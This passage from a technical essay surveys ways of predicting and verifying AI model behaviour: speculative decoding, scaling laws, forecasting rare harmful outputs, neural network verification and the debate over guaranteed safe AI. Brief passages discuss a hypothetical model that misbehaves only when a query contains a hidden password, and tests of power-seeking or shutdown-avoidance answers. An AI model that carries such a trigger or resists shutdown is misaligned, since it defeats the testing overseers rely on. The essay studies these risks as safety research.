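*SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of text. The table gives the average number of tokens per run with three guesses, so the maximum is four. The number in brackets is the constant acceptance rate that would produce that average by the formula above. The large models always wrote their most probable token.

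| Kind of text | Llama 3.3 70B, copying earlier phrases | Llama 3.3 70B, 1-billion-weight draft model | Qwen3-Next, built-in drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.54 | 2.72 (0.75) | 3.34 (0.88) |
| Multilingual | 1.91 | 2.59 (0.71) | 3.19 (0.85) |
| Maths | 1.43 | 2.43 (0.67) | 3.13 (0.84) |
| Reasoning | 1.34 | 2.46 (0.68) | 2.89 (0.79) |
| Summarization | 1.36 | 2.47 (0.68) | 2.66 (0.73) |
| Writing | 1.33 | 2.45 (0.68) | 2.46 (0.68) |
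| Roleplay | 1.15 | 2.14 (0.59) | 2.09 (0.57) |

Both drafters predict code best and roleplay worst. Copying phrases from earlier in the text usually does much worse than a trained drafter, though Liu and colleagues found that it can do better for code editing, where the output repeats much of the input.

The ranking differs between pairs of models, and how predictable a model looks depends partly on the model predicting it. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) tested an older and much smaller pair and found the highest acceptance for chat (0.57) and the lowest for algebra (0.52). Abdellatif suggests that the draft model had learned the stock phrases of chatbots but was poor at maths.

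Some rejections come from random sampling rather than from differences between the models. When Llama 3.3 chose its tokens at random according to their probabilities, the average with the 1-billion-weight draft model fell from 2.44 to 1.98 tokens per run. Zeng and Zanette (2026) point out in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* that a computer can draw the random numbers before drafting begins and use them to choose better guesses. In one test, this raised the average for Qwen3.8-27B from 3.28 to 3.94 with the same drafter.

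These acceptance rates are evidence against Kosowski and colleagues' claim that an efficient system can't be easily simulated. Either current language models aren't efficient in this sense, or the claim holds only for the tokens that draft models get wrong.

### Why the models agree

The two models may agree because both have learned to predict the same text. Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, make this precise. Let $r_p$ and $r_q$ be the average distances of the large and small models' probabilities from the true probabilities of the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the large model fits the text at least as well as the small one, then

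$$|\alpha - (1 - r_q)| \le r_p.$$

For example, if the large model is off by 0.05 and the small one by 0.25, the acceptance rate must be between 0.70 and 0.80. So when the large model's error is small, the acceptance rate mostly measures how well the small model predicts the text.

Results across languages fit this account. Sandler and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-weight model to draft for a 3-billion-weight one and found a 13% gap in acceptance between the best and worst languages. Japanese had the slowest generation and the lowest accuracy on the maths problems in the test. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) also finds that acceptance tends to be higher in languages with more training data.

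A draft model of this kind may therefore fail to predict the large model's own mistakes, just as the step-shaped function fails to predict those of Wolfram's array.

Engineers can partly correct this by training the drafter on the large model's output. In *AngelSpec* (2026), the chance that the first guess passed rose from 80% to 81% after such training, and the chance that all three passed rose from 27% to 52%. But a behaviour that appears once in a million responses will hardly ever be in the training data, so the drafter has little chance to learn it.

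Built-in drafters are weaker evidence for a shortcut than separate small models, because they usually start from the large model's internal activity and so reuse much of its computation.

Even a separate draft model shows only that some of the large model's tokens can be predicted with less computation. The draft model is also a trained network, and nobody knows in detail how it arrives at its guesses, so it doesn't explain why the large model wrote a particular token.

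### What the disagreements contain

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a small model would write the same token as a large one, using two of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Across 7.6 million tokens written by the large model, the small model would have written a different token only 11% of the time. Another language model then judged whether each difference changed the meaning or logic of the sentence. It classed slightly more than half of the differences as harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". The rest made up 4.9% of all tokens (2.8% in maths).

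Yet when the small model worked alone on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students, its accuracy was 4.8 times lower. Differences accumulate because each one changes the text the model continues from. At a rate of 2.8%, a 5,000-token solution contains 140 places where the small model's reasoning would depart from the large model's.

Fu and colleagues checked that these tokens were responsible by letting the large model write only the tokens where the difference mattered. The pair solved 16 of 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved alone. This method isn't practical because it requires running the large model to find those tokens, so the researchers trained a small network to spot them from the small model's output alone, which tends to be much more uncertain at those tokens. With the large model writing about 13% of the tokens, accuracy was 4.6 times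 that of the small model, which closed nearly all of the gap with the large model.

So the small model can predict most of the large model's output, but the large model's extra ability depends on the small share of tokens that the small model gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues find that rejections tend to occur where the large model's own probabilities are more spread out. In some of those places, several continuations would do equally well, but engineers can't simply ignore the rejections. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) tested looser rules that accept some guesses the exact rule would reject, and the rules that saved the most runs lost the most accuracy.

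An acceptance rate is even less informative about rare failures. In any one context, the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens can differ by at most $1-\alpha$. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the large model could therefore give a probability of up to 20% to a token that the small model never produces. The acceptance rate would have to be above 0.999999 to guarantee that the small model can produce a token that the large model produces one time in a million. The small model might share the large model's rare failures, but a high acceptance rate is no evidence that it does.

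### Scaling laws

Small models can also help predict a large one that nobody has trained yet. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their average loss, and extend it. A common formula for a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b},$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became, and the other constants come from the fit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts the improvement with more computation among the real regularities of deep learning, but notes that such predictions usually hold only in closely related settings.

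Average loss predicts particular abilities poorly. Suppose a 5,000-token solution has 200 critical tokens, all of which must be right, and a larger model raises the chance of getting each one right from 98% to 99.5%. If the chances are independent, the success rate rises from about 2% to 37%. The average loss over the whole solution falls by only about 0.0006, which would be very hard to see on a scaling curve. Rare failures have even less effect on the average.

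### Forecasting rare behaviours from samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict rare failures directly. Developers test a model on perhaps a thousand queries, but users may send it billions. A query that looks safe in testing may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, and Jones and colleagues use these small chances to forecast the worst queries in a much larger set:

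1. For each test query, measure the probability that the model produces the behaviour. For one specific harmful answer, the researchers can read this off from the model's token probabilities in a single run, even if the answer is far too unlikely to appear in samples.
2. Convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
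4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one query in 100,000.

If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the straight line means that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-2}$ chance. Ten times as many queries have halved the exponent. The forecast for one query in 10,000 is then $10^{-1}$, and for one in 100,000 it is $10^{-0.5}$, or about 32%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each could easily have found nothing.

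In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions for making dangerous chemicals or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

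The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it does in a real task.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar estimates to calculate the chance that at least one of $n$ queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. If a share $s$ of queries exceeds that level, the chance is $1-(1-s)^n$. For example, it is 63% when $s$ is one in a thousand and $n$ is a thousand. The researchers tested their forecasts by using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%, a much shorter extrapolation than those of Jones and colleagues.

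These forecasts are predictive shortcuts, since they use a thousand queries in place of a hundred thousand. But they aren't mechanistic estimates, because they assume that unseen queries continue the pattern of the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users send different kinds of query, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model. The fit also depends on only ten values, which may not reach far enough into the tail. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular password, and no test query contains it, then even if the line fits well, the test queries' probabilities may give no hint of the danger.

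## Whether verification is feasible

A forecast based on test queries can miss a password that none of the queries contains. A proof would catch it because the proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody thought to try. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works on all programs, but verifiers for particular kinds of network already exist and work well on some of them.

### What a verifier does

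A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output should have. It proves the property for every input in the set, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

Most leading verifiers use bound propagation, which works out a range for each unit in turn. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes several versions, the simplest of which is interval arithmetic. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and outputs their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

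1. Before the ReLU, both units have values between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so both units output something between 0 and 1.
3. The sum is therefore between 0 and 2.

The property is true, since the network computes the absolute value of $x$, which is never more than 1. But the verifier can't prove it because its upper bound of 2 is too loose. The bound becomes loose at step 3, where the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, although at least one of them outputs 0 for any given $x$.

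A method called CROWN avoids this by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. If the value $z$ going into a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l).$$

Here the two units output at most $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. When we add these limits, $x$ cancels and the total is 1, which proves the property.

Another solution is to split the problem into cases. If $x$ is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and intervals give a limit of 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the limit is the same. Splitting repeatedly, which is called branch and bound, makes a verifier complete. But each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

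Loose bounds also get looser as they pass through more layers. On networks that classify handwritten digits, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested using intervals instead of CROWN for some of the intermediate bounds. The final bounds changed by less than a millionth in a two-layer network, by up to about 6 in a four-layer one, and by nearly 800 in a six-layer one.

The looseness of the bounds depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems that extend universal approximation to verification. Roughly, if interval bounds can't verify a network, they can verify another network that closely approximates it, but the known construction probably makes that second network exponentially large.

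### Hard in the worst case

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for all such networks would therefore also give fast ways to solve thousands of other problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Suppose a formula contains the clause "A or B or not C", and the network's inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, we can add the term $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each input $x$, which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. The network adds up all these outputs, and the total can reach zero only if some assignment makes every clause true. Proving that the total is always positive is therefore as hard as proving that the formula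 has no solution.

Nobody trains networks to encode logical formulas, so the theorem leaves open how hard trained networks are to verify. The difficulty depends largely on how many units can switch between on and off across the allowed inputs. A unit that stays on computes a linear function, and one that stays off contributes nothing, so neither adds cases to check. A program called Relusplitter rewrites trained networks so that more units can switch. The rewritten networks compute exactly the same functions but are harder to verify, and they make up one set of test problems in the annual verification competition.

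Engineers can also train networks to be easy to verify, though this makes them less accurate. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 photographs. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could prove that the network's answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% of images correctly, and a verifier could prove this for 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly.

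### The 2026 competition

The competition's main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, on networks with about a hundred to 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Weights | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
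| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Correct turn advice over ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same answer throughout a box around a sentence's numerical representation | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after small changes to an image | 123 of 200 |
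| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |

The overall 94% depends on the choice of problems, which the participating teams made by vote. The sentence classifier accounts for almost a third of them, and without it the share solved falls to 91%. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems, the proposers removed cases that a simple method could verify, which lowers the share.

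A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem on the largest network but only 62% of those on transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. These transformers have two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but Ladner and colleagues warn that unsound verifiers may go undetected on this set, because its proposers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples.

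Verifiers are software too, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. The organizers would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Building a verifier has become easier, though. The runner-up's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming system, and it solved 3,108 problems.

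A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times larger than VGG-16 and 13 million times larger than the biggest of the competition's vision transformers. Memory alone is a serious obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores its own calculations. Splitting the work between processors helps, but the verifier's data for individual units can take up more space than the weights.

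Verifying a chatbot differs from verifying VGG-16 more in the kind of property to be proved than in the size of the network. Each proof about VGG-16 covers one photograph and small changes to it, but a proof that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice would have to cover every possible conversation. There are too many conversations to check one by one, so, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, proofs are practical only if the set of inputs has a compact description that the verifier can use. Limiting how fast the output can change with the input doesn't solve the problem, because such limits depend on distances between the numbers that represent tokens rather than on the text. They also stop a transformer from focusing sharply on one token, which many algorithms need.

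We can prove bounds on the probability that a large language model gives an unacceptable answer by exploring its possible answers one token at a time. *BEAVER* (2025) did this for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text, using five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For example, suppose the search has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 90% and unacceptable ones with a total of 3%. The chance of an unacceptable answer must then be between 3% and 10%, and more searching narrows the range. This works because the model gives a probability for every possible next token. But it requires running the model many times, and the bounds apply only to the prompts tested.

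### Compact proofs

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no explanation of what they do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

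Each network has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four numbers. The researchers found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller. The network then copies the number with the most weight. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, it puts about 77% of the weight on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so it outputs 50.

Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a lower limit on a network's accuracy from its weights. For each program, they proved that the limit is valid for every network with this layout. That argument doesn't change between networks, so the length of the proof for any one network is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

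The longest proof runs the network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. This takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes averages, so the combined effect of several smaller numbers must lie between their separate effects. A sequence might contain only its largest number, its last number and copies of one other number. If the network is right for every choice of that other number, it is also right when the other numbers are mixed. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also assumes the worst possible order, which saves more work but loosens the bound.

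The researchers shortened the proof further by using what they knew about the attention weights. A table of $64 \times 64$ scores determines how much attention the last number gives each other number. The scores depend almost entirely on the number receiving attention, so a list of 64 scores can nearly replace the table. Sufficiently small numbers get so little attention that the program can also treat them as one group and assume the worst case within it.

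| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Consider combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three, using the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for keeping related terms together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last row shows how understanding can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose a calculation adds two terms that depend on $y$, which is either 0 or 10. One term is $y$, and the other is $-y$ plus a small amount that depends on something else. The total is always close to 0, but adding the lowest value of each term gives about 0 − 10 = −10. This is the same mistake as in the two-unit example, where intervals allowed both units to output 1 at once. Gross and colleagues avoid it by moving the average effect of $y$ from one term to the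 other before looking for the worst case.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers it would take to describe the network's behaviour if the assumptions behind each proof were exactly true. The count fell from about a billion for the longest proof to about 16,000 for the second and 8,000 for the third. Among the shortest proofs, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention tables were closer to the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, because a plausible but wrong explanation won't give a good bound.

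These proofs cover all possible inputs, unlike the competition's proofs about single images. But the networks are tiny, and the shorter proofs guarantee much less accuracy than the networks achieve. A proven accuracy of 70% allows the network to fail three times in ten. Even the 95.3% proof allows about 60 times as many errors as the network makes, so it would be useless for ruling out a rare disaster.

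Later researchers applied the method to modular addition and to related tasks in algebra, where a more detailed explanation again gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. But people had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers as a combination of shared features. The error in one layer's description carries over to the next:

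$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error in layer } l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference. If $K_l$ is 10 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 100. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single layer but not for the whole model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does the reverse and uses existing verifiers to find parts of image networks that provably behave like the full network throughout a range of inputs. This gives firmer evidence for an explanation than testing on samples, but the guarantee again covers only the chosen range.

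### Absence of structure

Gross and colleagues found that noise was the main obstacle to short proofs. Their explanation leaves small errors in each matrix of weights, which hardly affect the network because they mostly cancel. But the researchers couldn't prove this without multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid.

For example, suppose a unit adds up 32 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 6 in size. A proof that can't rule out all the signs matching has to allow for a total of 32. If this gap compounds over four successive layers, the proof has to allow for an error about a thousand times larger than the typical one.

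ARC, which funded this work, concludes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to account for every way that parts of the network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with why the network works. Mathematicians face a similar difficulty with π. Its digits seem to occur equally often because nothing favours any of them, but it is very hard to prove that nothing does.

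Verification can be hard even if training finds simple programs. A network could have a short, readable algorithm along with millions of small leftover values from its random starting weights. The algorithm would explain the network's usual behaviour, but a proof would also have to show that the leftover values never combine to change the answer.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, it would estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, and it would treat the signs of the 32 errors as unrelated. The mechanistic estimates for random networks rely on the same kind of assumption. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC produced an explanation that roughly follows the 95.3% proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates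 are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits are.

People who study network internals already reason like this. If the weights connect a neuron that detects curves to a similar neuron in a later layer, they usually conclude that the first helps to activate the second, without proving that no other neuron cancels the effect.

To compare explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting. It adds the number of bits of coincidence that an explanation contains to the number that remain once we accept it:

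$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Someone with no explanation for this would give each of the 256 input combinations an even chance of producing FALSE, so their total surprise at seeing only TRUE would be 256 bits.

The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Noticing this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits.

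The circuit also has two halves, and wherever one has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. The NOT gates follow a pattern too. As a result, one half always computes the opposite of the other, so the final gate computes "something or its opposite", which is always TRUE.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
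| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total surprise by itself, but it makes the final explanation possible. That explanation is also a proof, though a good heuristic explanation doesn't have to be one. Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length. Under it, a table of memorized facts is a good enough explanation if no general rule gives a lower total.

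A heuristic estimate lacks the certainty of a proof, because it can change if someone points out a connection it missed, such as a link between conditions it treated as independent. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the estimates reliable, but it has no finished theory of how thorough the search must be. Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, the search isn't guaranteed to succeed. Someone can also defeat inspection of a network's weights by disguising its structure, however simple the underlying program is.

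### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers nonetheless think that advanced AI needs proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose building systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

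The strongest reason for optimism is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An AI system that nobody understands or trusts could write a program and a proof that the program is safe. If a small, reliable checker accepts the proof, we can use the program without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have also proposed using AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code with provable properties. Gross and colleagues cite work that automated this kind of translation for very small recurrent networks.

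The approach would avoid much of the difficulty of verifying large networks, but critics doubt that anyone can build the specification and the world model. One ARC researcher, giving a personal view in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, writes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that we can't model the physical world well enough to get strong guarantees about the most serious threats.

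The competition's problems show how hard it is to specify what we want. The sentence classifier should give the same answer when someone rewords a sentence. Its designers generated rewordings, converted them to numbers, and asked verifiers to check the smallest box containing them all. The box could include sentences with a different meaning and leave out rewordings that nobody generated, so a proof about it is only indirect evidence about meaning. The aircraft problems are better suited to proof because engineers can express their requirements as ranges of speed, distance and angle. The proof still covers only the network's advice, not the sensors that supply its inputs or the pilot who receives the advice.

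Proponents can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include every outcome its designers can't rule out, and a proof that holds for all of them also holds for what actually happens. But a model that includes too many outcomes may make every useful action look unsafe, just as loose intervals made a safe network impossible to verify. I think the case for guarantees is therefore much stronger for software and narrow control systems than for an assistant that gives advice on any subject.

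Simple weights would not solve this problem. Even if a chatbot were a hundred lines of readable code, proving that it never helps anyone make a weapon would require a formal definition of "help" that covers how someone might combine several harmless-looking answers. ARC's estimates require a definition too, because calculating the probability of a catastrophe requires specifying which outcomes count as one.
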